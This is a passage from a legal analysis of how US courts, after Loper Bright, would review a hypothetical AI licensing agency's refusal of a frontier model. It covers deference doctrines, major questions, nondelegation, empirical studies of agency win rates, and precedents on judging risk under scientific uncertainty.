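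Where Congress left no such choice, the agency's opinion can still influence the judges. Under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), a court gives an agency's interpretation weight according to its power to persuade. Thorough consideration, sound reasoning and consistency over time all add weight. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court kept this approach and noted that an agency's view may be especially informative where it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. A new AI agency would have technical staff and could publish its interpretation soon after Congress passed the statute, both of which would help. But it would have no long practice to cite, and if it redefined catastrophic risk for each generation of models, its inconsistency would reduce the weight a court gave its interpretation.

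Courts disagree about how much Skidmore matters now. According to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron's End*, some observers thought the Ninth Circuit had applied it so generously that it revived Chevron, while the Fifth Circuit questioned whether it has any value. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), written by a lawyer who represented the fishing companies in Loper Bright, argues that most courts have not followed the Ninth Circuit.

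### Phrases an AI statute might use

Congress might let the agency suspend a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". Judges would probably interpret "imminent" themselves, with help from older laws. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), the Supreme Court held that "imminent and substantial endangerment" in a waste law requires a threat that exists now, although the harm may come later. By analogy, a developer about to publish a model's weights could create an imminent risk even if an attacker would need a year to use them. The agency would find it harder to argue that a trained model poses an imminent risk if the developer had no plans to release it.

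"Catastrophic" is harder, because it is a matter of degree. Congress could set a number, as California did in its 2025 frontier AI law, which refers to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Without a number, the agency would argue that such an imprecise word leaves the threshold to its judgement. The developer would reply that Congress chose an extreme word to confine the agency to extreme cases. Loper Bright does not settle this, because it is unclear whether its examples of statutes that grant discretion are a complete list. Goodwin and Holm (2026) think a court could have found discretion in phrases such as "crime of child abuse", but in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* they found courts that had declined to do so.

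"Reasonable assurance of safety" gives the agency more discretion, because "reasonable" is one of the Supreme Court's examples of a flexible word. It also disadvantages the developer when the evidence is poor, since the applicant has to supply the assurance. But US medical device law also requires a "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, and there Congress told the FDA to weigh the probable benefit to health against the probable risk of injury. Judges often presume that legislators who borrow an established phrase also borrow its meaning. A developer could therefore argue that the AI agency had to count Model M's benefits as well as its dangers. The agency could answer that nuclear regulators also use a "reasonable assurance" standard and do not weigh the cost of safety against the minimum protection the public must have.

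"Appropriate" is the broadest of these terms, but it still has limits. Congress told EPA to regulate certain power plant emissions if it found this "appropriate and necessary", and the agency decided that it could ignore cost when making that finding. The Supreme Court held in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) that it could not. If Congress let an AI agency impose "appropriate" conditions on Model M, the agency could choose between vetting customers and capping use. But a court might well object if the agency refused to consider what either condition would cost the developer and its users.

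### Law and fact in the refusal of Model M

These phrases mix two kinds of issue that courts now treat very differently. Bolinder (2026), in *Dodging Chevron's Redux*, urges judges to decide first, for themselves, whether the agency has any power to act, how far that power extends and whether Congress could constitutionally grant it. Only then should they ask whether the agency used its power sensibly, and on that question they should be highly deferential. He thinks a judge who merges the two inquiries could end up deferring to the agency on the law again, as courts did under Chevron.

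For Model M, the court would decide without deference what "presents a catastrophic risk" means. That includes how severe the harm must be, whether a risk counts if it depends on a crime by a future user, and whether the agency may refuse a model because the evidence fails to exclude a danger. Once the court has answered those questions, it is largely up to the agency to judge what the trial shows and to set the pass mark if Congress has left it open.

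The agency could lose on the legal question even if the court accepted all its scientific claims. The trial results were consistent with both a large increase in danger and no increase. The agency therefore has a reasonable case if the statute lets it refuse approval whenever a large increase remains possible, but a weak one if it must prove that the model probably increases the danger. Validated test criteria would make this legal question less important, because the evidence would more often satisfy both readings of the statute or neither.

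Some questions fall between law and policy. Suppose everyone agreed that Model M raised novices' success by exactly 17 points. Deciding whether that amounts to a "catastrophic risk" would still require applying a legal term to settled facts. In the 1940s, the Supreme Court sometimes deferred to agencies on such questions, for example when the National Labor Relations Board decided that newsboys were "employees". Loper Bright describes the Court's practice in that period as inconsistent, and Americans for Prosperity Foundation concedes that it remains unclear what deference, if any, an agency should receive on such mixed questions.

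Congress could avoid much of the uncertainty by telling the agency to define catastrophic risk, though the exact wording would matter. The nuclear statute that Loper Bright cites as an example requires the Commission to define its term "by regulations". An AI agency with a similar instruction would be in a weak position if it issued no regulation and first announced its definition in the letter refusing Model M.

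### Old statutes and major questions

This analysis assumes that Congress has passed an AI licensing law. Without one, an agency might try to claim licensing power under an older statute. It would then face the major questions doctrine, under which courts look for clear authority from Congress before accepting that an agency has a power of great economic or political significance.

In 1996 the FDA claimed authority over tobacco, arguing that nicotine was a "drug" under its existing statute, a plausible reading of the word alone. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), in part because Congress had passed separate tobacco laws on the assumption that the FDA had no such power. Congress expressly granted the authority in 2009, in the statute that Reynolds later relied on in its e-cigarette case.

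In more recent cases, the government has again claimed very large powers under broad phrases. In 2022 the Court refused to read a duty to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions" as a power to impose a vaccine mandate on 84 million Americans. That year it also held that EPA could not force a national shift away from coal under its authority to choose the "best system of emission reduction." In 2023 it held that a power to "waive or modify" rules on student aid did not let the government cancel $430 billion of debt.

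The doctrine came up again in the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 2026). President Trump had declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs on imports from nearly every country. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" importation during an emergency. The Court held by six votes to three that the Act does not authorise tariffs. A majority based this on the text, because Congress had listed nine powers without mentioning tariffs or duties, and the government could not identify any other statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax.

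Only three of the six, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine. They pointed out that no president had used the Act for tariffs in its half-century, and that the government itself cited projections of $4 trillion in deficit reduction. They rejected an exception for emergency statutes because emergencies can serve as a pretext for taking power from Congress. Justice Kagan, writing for the other three, thought ordinary interpretation was enough. The tariff decision therefore produced no new majority opinion on the doctrine, though the decisions on coal and student debt still bind lower courts.

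An AI agency's chances in court would depend on what it tried to do. Bullock notes that the Federal Trade Commission already has some authority to stop deceptive advertising that uses AI, under a 1938 ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". If the Commission claimed that releasing any unlicensed frontier model was an "unfair" practice, it would be using old words for a new and very large purpose, much as the FDA did with nicotine. A reporting duty would be easier to defend. The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to make companies report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and Hyperdimensional's July 2024 essay *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI* said the Act plainly allowed this. But the power to require reports does not obviously include the power to ban the models reported.

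Court rulings are harder to predict when national security is involved. The three dissenters in the tariff case would have exempted foreign affairs from the doctrine. Roberts refused to exempt tariffs, because the Constitution gives Congress alone the power to impose them in peacetime, but he left open whether the doctrine applies to other foreign affairs powers. The 1977 Act expressly allows a president to "prohibit" exportation, so an order that kept a model from foreign users would have firmer support in the text than the tariffs did. But the Act covers only property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, so it is a poor basis for stopping a purely domestic release.

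If Congress had expressly given an agency the power to refuse frontier models, the major questions doctrine would matter little in a dispute over Model M, even with billions of dollars at stake. It could become important again if the agency used its power over individual releases to halt all large training runs in the country.

### How much Congress may hand over

Congress cannot avoid judicial review by giving the agency unlimited discretion. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not transfer its lawmaking power, so a statute must contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The test is lenient, and the Supreme Court has used the doctrine to strike down delegations to the government in only two cases, both in 1935.

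The Supreme Court declined to toughen its nondelegation test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The case concerned a fund, paid for by telecommunications companies, that subsidises telephone and internet service for groups including poor households and rural areas. Congress had not fixed the companies' contributions but had told the Federal Communications Commission to collect enough to provide "sufficient" support. Challengers argued that this amounted to an unlimited power to tax. The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three, holding that Congress had set out a general policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority. The statute did not need a numerical cap because "sufficient" set both a minimum and a maximum on what the Commission could collect.

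An AI statute could probably meet that standard without stating a pass mark. In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), the Court upheld a clean-air provision that told EPA to set limits "requisite to protect the public health", and said it had never required a statute to specify how much of a harm is too much. On that reasoning, Congress could tell an agency to refuse models that present a catastrophic risk, describe the kinds of harm it means, and let the agency set the tolerable level. A law that let officials block any AI system when they thought it "appropriate" would be more likely to be struck down, because the Court expects more guidance when the power is wider.

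In *A New Age Dawns on First Street*, Mulvey and Pepson (2026) think the Court now addresses many nondelegation concerns by interpreting statutes, through Loper Bright and the major questions doctrine, instead of striking them down. Courts are therefore more likely to read an AI agency's powers narrowly than to invalidate the statute that grants them. Drafters who give the agency more discretion leave judges less to decide under Loper Bright, but a vaguer grant invites judges to read limits into it.

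### What courts have done since 2024

Several researchers have measured how agencies fare in court without Chevron. The usual baseline is *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker, 2017), which examined appeals court decisions from 2003 to 2013 that cited Chevron. Goodwin and Holm of the Center for Progressive Reform, a pro-regulation advocacy group, studied lower-court rulings from the first 14 months after Loper Bright. *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025) covered the first six months and separated new rules from orders, which include licensing.

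| Study | Type of case | Agency won |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Walker | All interpretations, 2003–2013 | 71% of 1,558 |
| Goodwin and Holm | All cases | 52 of 91 (57%) |
| Goodwin and Holm | Court found that Congress gave the agency discretion | 16 of 18 (89%) |
| Goodwin and Holm | Court chose the best reading itself | 27 of 49 (55%) |
| Goodwin and Holm | Court found the words unambiguous | 4 of 19 (21%) |
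| Goodwin and Holm | Earlier precedent settled the meaning | 5 of 5 |
| Craig | Direct challenges to new rules | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Craig | Agency orders | 54 of 76 (71%) |

Agencies appear to win less often than they did under Chevron, although the drop from 71% to 57% compares different courts and different mixes of cases. Skidmore made no visible difference. Goodwin and Holm found that courts used it in 15 of the 49 cases where they chose the best reading themselves, and agencies won eight of those 15. A "win" in their study means only that the court accepted the agency's reading of the statute, and courts still struck down a few of the rules for other reasons.

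The figure of 16 out of 18 is weaker evidence for writing discretion into an AI statute than it appears, because a finding of discretion partly reflects the outcome. A judge who finds that Congress gave the agency a choice is already most of the way to upholding its decision. The same judge, if unconvinced by the agency, might have called the words unambiguous and ruled against it. The cases therefore do not show that an agency would have won 89% of the time if Congress had added the word "appropriate" to its statute.

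Craig's figure for new rules also exaggerates the effect of Loper Bright. It counts court decisions, so several rulings against one unpopular rule count several times, and it includes temporary blocks. She thinks many of the rules would have lost in court anyway. Her result for orders is more relevant to Model M. Courts treated disputes over orders as questions about the limits of the agency's authority only five times, against 18 times for rules. She suggests that orders mostly apply a statute in routine ways, while rules are more likely to take it in a new direction. But many of the orders in her sample concern deportation, benefits or labour disputes, where agencies and courts have decades of precedent, while the first order refusing a frontier model would have no such precedent.

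Ending Chevron deference sometimes makes no difference to the result. The D.C. Circuit had upheld an energy regulator's reading of a power-generation law as reasonable under Chevron. When it reconsidered the case in September 2025, it upheld the same reading as "the best view of the statute", according to the newsletter Recasting Regulations (2025). The choice of judges may matter more. Bloomberg Government's *Growing Judicial Polarization Complicates NLRB's Court Tests* (2026) reports that since March 2021 the NLRB has won 70% of its appeals before panels with Republican-appointed majorities and 81% before panels with Democratic-appointed majorities. That 11-point gap is not much smaller than the 14-point fall between the Chevron-era study and Goodwin and Holm's.

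### How much AI regulation lost

Justice Kagan, dissenting in Loper Bright, included AI among the subjects on which courts would now play a commanding role. "What rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?" she asked. A month before the ruling, Bullock had explained why losing Chevron would be a concern for AI. Chevron's defenders valued it because agencies know more than judges and can react faster than Congress, and both advantages matter for AI, which is poorly understood and whose abilities change unpredictably. Bullock expected that without Chevron, agencies would issue fewer and more cautious rules, and thought rules based on old statutes would be hurt most.

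He was probably right about old statutes, but Chevron's end only partly explains their weakness. By 2024 the Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency under Chevron for eight years, and it had already begun to demand clear authority for major claims of agency power. An agency that tried to license frontier models under a 1938 consumer protection law would have struggled in court even if Loper Bright had gone the other way. The effect of Chevron's end is clearer for modest measures, such as a rule that extends an existing safety duty to AI products. Under Chevron, the agency could have won with a reasonable reading of an ambiguous word, but now it must persuade a judge that its reading is the best one.

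Hyperdimensional predicted that agencies might instead respond by turning to guidance, recommendations and private emails that courts rarely review. The voluntary arrangement for frontier models set up in June 2026 resembles that prediction, though nothing suggests that Loper Bright caused it.

On the more optimistic view, which Bullock shares, Congress can restore most of the deference agencies lost. Liberal and conservative jurists agree that a statute may leave policy choices to an agency, and Bullock suggests that Congress could let the Commerce Department define "frontier model". A court would then ask whether the definition fell within the department's discretion, rather than look for the best definition itself. The cases since 2024 are consistent with this view, though the doubts about the 16 wins out of 18 still apply. None of the studies reports a case about an AI licensing law,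 because Congress has not passed one.

When Congress expressly lets an agency define certain terms, that power doesn't extend to the statute's other terms. Suppose Congress lets the agency define "frontier model" and "catastrophic risk" but leaves "release" undefined, and everyone at the time takes "release" to mean publishing a model's weights or selling access to it. Five years later, a developer keeps its most capable model for its own staff and uses thousands of copies to run its research. The agency believes this is just as dangerous as a sale and wants to treat it as a release. Under Chevron, the agency could have adopted that reading if the word could reasonably be read that way, and changed it later if the technology changed again. Under Loper Bright, a judge would ask what "release" meant when Congress passed the law, and if that meaning excluded internal use, the agency would need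 Congress to amend the statute.

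## Why courts often uphold safety judgments made under scientific uncertainty

*Loper Bright* left in place the deference courts give agencies on findings of fact. Courts give agencies particular latitude when those findings are scientific or technical, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *When Is Expertise-Based Deference Warranted?* (2025). An AI agency that had refused Model M based on evidence from 60 volunteers would need that latitude.

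### Nuclear waste and the zero-release assumption

The best-known statement of this deference comes from a dispute about nuclear waste. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major decision before they make it, so boards that licensed nuclear plants had to account for the fuel each plant would use and the waste it would leave. In 1974 the nuclear regulator adopted Table S-3 so that the boards would not have to repeat this work for every plant. The table listed the resources that a typical reactor's fuel consumes in a year and the pollution it causes. It had no entry for long-term leaks of the most dangerous waste because the regulator's staff believed that engineers would find a way to isolate it completely, which lawyers came to call the "zero release" assumption.

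The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued. During the litigation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission readopted its zero-release assumption in a 1979 rule. The Commission acknowledged that water might enter the repository after a geological fault, a meteor strike or human digging, dissolve the waste and carry it out. It called the evidence that a suitable site existed "tentative but favorable". Its staff conceded that nobody could rigorously verify the risks over such long periods, but they had modelled how contaminated water would flow from a failed repository and judged the consequences small. The Commission concluded that the probabilities favoured zero release, and told licensing boards to use that figure without weighing the doubts again for each plant.

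The D.C. Circuit struck the rule down in 1982 because it prevented uncertainty that the Commission itself admitted from ever counting against a plant. The Environmental Law Reporter (1983) quoted opposing accounts of the rule's assumption. One described it as "a single figure" in a cautious table, and the other read it as a promise of no effect on humanity for 250,000 years.

The Supreme Court reversed 8–0 in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). Justice O'Connor stressed that the Commission had made the assumption for a limited purpose and was running separate programmes to choose a disposal method and a site. She also accepted that the table as a whole overstated the harm, since the Commission had assumed that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before the repository was sealed. She added that the Commission was making predictions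 "at the frontiers of science", where a reviewing court "must generally be at its most deferential". Judges had only to check that the Commission had considered the relevant factors and rationally connected the facts to its choice.

That phrase is better remembered than the facts of the case, which were unusually favourable to the Commission. The challengers did not dispute that zero release was probable. They objected only to the Commission's refusal to let licensing boards consider the uncertainty. Even a commissioner who disliked the table thought it "virtually inconceivable" that it should decide whether a plant got its licence. Elliott (2021) criticises courts for turning a casual remark into a standard of review, a habit he calls "judging by aphorism". The Court supported the remark by citing a 1980 case about workplace benzene that the regulator had lost.

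### Acting before anyone has proved harm

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission allowed an activity based on an optimistic assumption, but courts have also upheld agencies that restricted one based on a pessimistic assumption. In the early 1970s EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol in stages, under a provision of the Clean Air Act covering fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Lead was plainly toxic at high doses, but people also absorbed it from food, water and old paint, and EPA could not isolate the harm caused by car exhaust. Makers of lead additives argued that the agency had to prove actual harm.

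A panel of the D.C. Circuit agreed with the challengers to EPA's limits on lead in gasoline, but the full court reversed by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that something can endanger people before it has hurt anyone, and that a small chance of a great harm can be as dangerous as a large chance of a lesser one. Where the statute is precautionary and the evidence uncertain, he wrote, the court would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect". EPA could draw conclusions from suggestive studies as long as it explained those conclusions.

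Judges would now interpret "endanger" without deferring to the agency. Judge Wright's acceptance of incomplete evidence in *Ethyl* should still hold, because it concerned the agency's assessment of facts. *Ethyl* is the more useful precedent when an AI agency refuses to approve a model, and *Baltimore Gas* is more useful when the agency approves one.

### Missing data and the limits of a study

An agency may also decide without data it would have liked. The Federal Communications Commission had long limited how many newspapers and broadcast stations one company could own in the same area. In 2017 it concluded that three of these rules were no longer needed. A federal appeals court blocked the change because the Commission had too little evidence of how it would affect ownership by women and racial minorities. The Commission had asked the public for such evidence and received very little.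 An advocacy group had submitted studies suggesting that earlier loosening of the rules had reduced minority and female ownership, but the Commission interpreted the figures differently.

The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the FCC in *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021). Justice Kavanaugh wrote that agencies often lack perfect data, and that the APA imposes no general duty on them to conduct or commission their own studies. A court need only ensure that the agency stayed within a "zone of reasonableness". The Federalist Society's *Arbitrary and Capricious Review at the Court After FCC v. Prometheus* notes that Kavanaugh had used the same phrase a year earlier, when he dissented in part from a ruling against the government on immigration. The article leaves open whether the stricter or the more lenient approach would prevail.

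The Court returned to the subject in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote basin in Utah, after an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit found the study inadequate because the Board had not analysed the extra drilling in the basin or the extra refining on the Gulf Coast. The Supreme Court reversed, again by eight votes to none. Kranz and Perls (2025) explain in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* that judges must defer to an agency on how long and detailed a study should be and on "where to draw the line" between the effects it examines and those it leaves out.

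A licensing agency could quote that passage if a challenger demanded one more test of Model M. The rest of the decision would help the agency less. Justice Sotomayor and two colleagues reached the same result without relying on deference, because the Board could not reject a railway over the harm done by the oil it carried. The majority also held that the Board did not have to study other people's separate projects, which it could not regulate. A developer might cite this to argue that an AI agency should ignore crimes by future users, but the Court was interpreting NEPA, which requires agencies to produce a report and does not dictate what they decide. A statute aimed at catastrophic misuse would presumably make those users the agency's main concern. Kranz and Perls add that the Court did not overrule older decisions requiring a "searching and careful" review.

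### When reasons run out

Under these rulings, judges should be patient with agencies that lack evidence. Vermeule (2017), in *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law*, goes further and argues that judges sometimes demand reasons that cannot exist under deep uncertainty, where nobody has a sound basis for assigning probabilities to the outcomes. He distinguishes a first-order reason, which favours one option over the others, from a second-order reason for choosing something rather than nothing. An agency under a legal deadline may have an excellent second-order reason to decide but no first-order reason to prefer any option. In his view, a court should then uphold whichever option the agency picks.

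Vermeule's main example is the Interior Secretary's decision on whether the flat-tailed horned lizard was a threatened species. Scientists had discredited the old method of estimating its numbers, which relied on counting droppings, and a newer method of catching, marking and recapturing the animals had not yet produced reliable results. The Secretary found that the populations were persisting. In 2009 an appeals court rejected that finding, reasoning that a lack of evidence of decline is not evidence of persistence. Vermeule replies that the record would not have supported the opposite finding either. He sides with the dissenting judge, who called the matter a guessing contest in which one might defer to "the government umpire".

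He suggests that judges can recognise such cases by asking whether they could have struck down the opposite decision on the same ground. Persistent disagreement among qualified experts is another sign. A court could also ask the agency to say openly that it has run out of reasons, and an agency that expects to be in court again would hesitate to say so falsely.

Vermeule thinks neither logic nor law requires an agency in doubt to assume the worst. Decision theorists allow a rational person to plan for the worst case, the best case or any weighted mixture of the two, and he would leave the choice of weight to the agency unless Congress has set it. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld the removal of a rule that had required agencies to analyse worst cases, noting that the rule overemphasised highly speculative harms. Caution can also favour approval,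 since refusing a model might deprive defenders of the tool they need to stop an attack that someone else's model made possible.

Vermeule does not want courts to accept every agency claim of scientific uncertainty. The National Park Service once let more cruise ships into Glacier Bay, Alaska, without a full environmental study, although its own record showed that inexpensive research could resolve the uncertainty about their effects. He thinks the court was right to insist on the research. When nobody knows whether more research would help, he would let the agency decide when to stop.

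In a post on Notice & Comment, a blog about administrative law, the author objects that Congress, not an agency, should choose when there are no reasons to prefer one option over another. The agency could gather the evidence, explain why it doesn't settle the question, and leave legislators to "flip the coin". The author concedes that gridlock makes this difficult. Gridlock is a bigger problem under a licensing law, because a model stays off the market until someone approves it, so waiting for Congress has the same effect as refusing approval.

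Vermeule also acknowledges that courts have not embraced his theory. Justice Kagan wrote in a 2011 deportation case that the Supreme Court would reverse a policy based on flipping a coin "in an instant". Vermeule reads her as condemning criteria with no connection to the purpose of the law, but government lawyers would take a serious risk if they relied on that reading to defend a decision about a frontier model.

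### An invented example

Suppose that releasing a model would bring $50 billion in benefits, that a catastrophe caused by the model would cost $10 trillion, and that refusing it would bring neither. If p is the probability of the catastrophe, the expected gain from approval is

$50 billion − p × $10 trillion

The expected gain is zero when the probability p = 50 billion / 10 trillion = 0.005, or 0.5%. An agency that cared only about expected gains would approve the model below that probability and refuse it above. Suppose credible experts put the probability anywhere from 0.01% to 5%.

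| Probability of catastrophe | Expected loss | Net value of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (lowest estimate) | $1 billion | +$49 billion |
| 0.22% (geometric mean of the two extremes) | $22 billion | +$28 billion |
| 0.5% (break-even) | $50 billion | 0 |
| 2.5% (ordinary average of the two extremes) | $250 billion | −$200 billion |
| 5% (highest estimate) | $500 billion | −$450 billion |

Approval and refusal both fit the evidence. The ordinary average of the highest and lowest estimates supports refusal, while the geometric mean, which statisticians often prefer when estimates differ by large multiples, supports approval. An agency that used an ordinary weighted average of the two would refuse the model if it gave the higher estimate more than about a tenth of the weight.

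On Vermeule's argument, a judge should not require proof that the probability is above 0.5%, which would overturn every refusal, or proof that it is below 0.5%, which would overturn every approval. The judge could still ask whether the highest and lowest estimates were credible and whether the agency had admitted how far apart they were. There would be less reason to defer if better tests narrowed the range. If the highest credible estimate fell to 0.3%, for example, every estimate would favour approval, and the agency would need some other reason to refuse.

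The break-even calculation also applies only if the agency may count benefits. If Congress told it to refuse any model without a reasonable assurance of safety, whatever the benefits, the break-even point would be irrelevant. The agency would have to decide how much risk is compatible with that assurance, and the experts would still disagree by a factor of 500 about how much risk there was.

### The case for a harder look

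Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, argues that courts should be more suspicious when an agency accepts a small chance of an enormous disaster from the government's own research. In 2000 a Department of Energy laboratory started a particle collider that critics feared might create "strange matter" and, in theory, destroy the Earth. One risk model had put the chance of producing a dangerous particle at no more than one in 10,000, which the laboratory's experts called "a comfortable margin of error". Johnson notes that regulators frequently act against private companies over a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person.

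Johnson multiplies the probability of a disaster by the number of people it would kill, so a one-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone on Earth is equivalent to more than 700,000 certain deaths. That overstates the danger of the collider, because one in 10,000 was an upper limit, not an estimate, and a later version of the experts' report lowered the limit to one in 100,000. Johnson accepts that the true probability was small, but he objects that the people who judged it acceptable belonged to the organisation that wanted to run the experiment.

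He expects such agencies to misjudge risk because they gain from the project while the public bears the danger, and because scientists have the same biases as everyone else. He doubts politicians will correct them, since a threat that sounds like science fiction is hard to take seriously. He therefore thinks generalist judges may have "surprising advantages", and would let people sue over these projects and have a court assess the danger without deferring to the agency.

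Johnson and Vermeule disagree mainly about whether agencies err in a predictable direction. If agencies' mistakes are random, judges have no reason to think they can do better. If officials are biased towards projects they want, an outsider can correct for that bias even without knowing more science. Johnson's evidence applies to AI licensing only by analogy, because a licensing agency judges someone else's product. The analogy would be closer if the government wanted to use the model itself, as the Pentagon wanted to use Claude, or if Congress had also told the agency to promote the AI industry.

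His argument gives judges a reason to distrust approvals, but officials can also be biased toward refusal. An agency that approves a model which later causes a disaster will face an inquiry, while few people will notice the benefits lost to a mistaken refusal. Reviewing approvals, but not refusals, more strictly would add to that bias. Courts would also often have no case to review, because members of the public struggle to establish standing to challenge an approval.

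### How often agencies win

Agencies usually win when a challenger calls their decision arbitrary. Gersen and Vermeule (2016), in *Thin Rationality Review*, counted 64 such challenges that the Supreme Court had decided since its 1982 term. Agencies won all but five, or 92%. Counting three more cases that they lost partly on the meaning of a statute lowers the rate to 88%. Gersen and Vermeule conclude that *Baltimore Gas* represents the Court's approach better than the stricter car-safety ruling it issued weeks later. Environmental plaintiffs have lost all 18 cases that the Court has decided under the National Environmental Policy Act, according to Lazarus (2025), in *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law*.

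Agencies win less often in the appeals courts, where most cases end. *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review* (Miles and Sunstein, 2008) covered 653 published rulings from 1996 to 2006 on decisions by EPA and the National Labor Relations Board, and the agencies won 64% of them. But Gersen and Vermeule point out that 554 of those cases came from the labour board, which seldom decides scientific questions. EPA won nearly 80% of the other 99. Gersen and Vermeule also cite David Zaring's review of earlier studies, which found that agencies won about 70% of cases whichever legal standard the judges applied.

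None of these studies isolates decisions made under scientific uncertainty, so the EPA figure is the closest guide to an AI case. It may still mislead, because the cases that reach a court are not a random sample. Agencies that expect strict judges prepare better records and so win more often, which can make strict judges look lenient. The government's lawyers also tend to choose strong cases when deciding which defeats to appeal to the Supreme Court. Gersen and Vermeule admit that they cannot rule out these effects.

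Politics also affects the results. *Depoliticizing Administrative Law* (Miles and Sunstein, 2008) found that Republican appointees were significantly more likely to strike down liberal agency decisions than conservative ones, and that Democratic appointees did the reverse. Voting was most partisan on panels of judges all appointed by presidents of the same party. A developer challenging a refusal might therefore do better or worse depending on the panel, whatever the evidence on Model M.

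The Supreme Court count is also ten years old. Since then the Court has rejected the government's reasons for adding a citizenship question to the census and for ending protections for young immigrants. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024) it blocked major pollution limits because it thought the agency had explained them inadequately. Wildermuth's *The Brave New World of Administrative Law* (2026) lists that decision among the signs of the Court's scepticism towards agencies. But the Court deferred to the agency in *Seven County* a year later, so it has not moved consistently in one direction.

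### Model M at the frontier

These precedents give the agency that refused Model M a reasonably strong defense. If the court reads the statute to allow refusal when a large increase in danger remains possible, *Ethyl* supports acting before anyone has proved harm. The agency would also have expert support, and the developer would have to show that the decision was arbitrary.

The agency could have made an equally good case for approving the model on the same results, since the trial had not shown that Model M helped anyone. A safety group that managed to get into court would have to show that no reasonable agency could have taken the optimistic view, and *Baltimore Gas* makes that difficult.

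Model M is still a harder case for the government than nuclear waste was. The zero-release figure was one line in a table that erred on the side of caution overall, and hardly anyone expected it to decide whether a plant got its licence, whereas the trial of 60 volunteers would decide whether Model M reached the market. The Commission had also spent years on its rule, while an AI agency might have a few weeks and no earlier cases to draw on. A judge who considered O'Connor's reasons, and not just her phrase, could fairly conclude that they apply only partly to Model M.

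The developer's best argument may be that the agency could have learned more from a trial with 120 people in each group, which would cost little compared with the revenue at stake. Vermeule's treatment of Glacier Bay suggests that a court could insist on such a trial, but the Park Service had a duty under NEPA to investigate, and *Prometheus* holds that the APA creates no such general duty. Unless the licensing statute required a larger trial, the developer would be wise to run one itself and submit the results before the agency decided, so that they entered the administrative record. If about 30% succeeded in each of the two larger groups, the interval would run from roughly −12 to +12 points. The agency could no longer justify a refusal by pointing to the 40-point increase that the smaller trial left possible, though it could still argue that 12 points was too many.

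## When courts have rejected the test or the evidence

Judges have still overturned safety regulators' decisions because of flaws in a test or in the evidence behind a number. The nearest precedents for a challenge to an unvalidated AI test are two rulings against the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for American vehicles. Chemical regulators have instead lost because they could not show, or had not tried to show, as much danger as the statute required.

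### The crash-test dummy

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 required every NHTSA standard to be practicable, meet the need for safety and be "stated in objective terms". In the early 1970s the agency ordered carmakers to protect occupants who did nothing to protect themselves, which in practice meant fitting airbags. To show that a car complied, its maker would crash it into a barrier at 30 mph with dummies in the seats. The car failed if instruments recorded forces on a dummy above set limits.

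NHTSA took its description of the dummy from a Society of Automotive Engineers document. In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found three gaps in that description. It allowed the neck to be anything from very stiff to very flexible, which changed the forces on the head. It allowed the chest to be built in such different ways that two compliant dummies could give widely different readings. It also lacked specific requirements for how to build the head, so the forces that reached the measuring instrument varied too. A carmaker could therefore pass its own test and fail the government's with an identical car.

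NHTSA had never said that its test was fully objective. It had adopted the dummy as the best available, conceding that the results might not be "totally reproducible", and the engineers' own subcommittee had said the document should serve only as a guide. The agency promised better specifications later and said that, until then, it would not penalise a company whose own test was sound if the dummies caused the difference in results. The judges called that assurance illusory because officials would have to make several subjective judgements to apply it.

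The court held that an objective test must be able to give identical results when someone exactly duplicates the conditions. The test must demonstrate compliance decisively through a rational procedure, and compliance must depend on instrument readings, not on people's opinions. The court struck down the dummy specification and postponed the airbag requirement until a reasonable time after NHTSA had written a better specification. NHTSA won most of the other arguments. The court found substantial evidence for the agency's preference for airbags over belts and agreed that it could make companies develop technology that did not yet exist. But the court ruled that NHTSA could not make companies develop a safety device and the means of testing it at the same time.

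Judge William Miller disagreed with that last point. He thought "objective" meant only "measurable", and that Congress had left NHTSA free to make the industry help develop the tests. He noted that under the majority's definition, even a rule that a dummy must stay inside a car that rolls over would be invalid, because a person has to check compliance by eye.

NHTSA issued new dummy specifications in 1973. In a later conference paper, Rhule interprets the court's definition as requiring both repeatability and reproducibility. Roughly, repeatability means that the same dummy gives the same reading twice, and reproducibility means that a second dummy built to the same specification also gives that reading.

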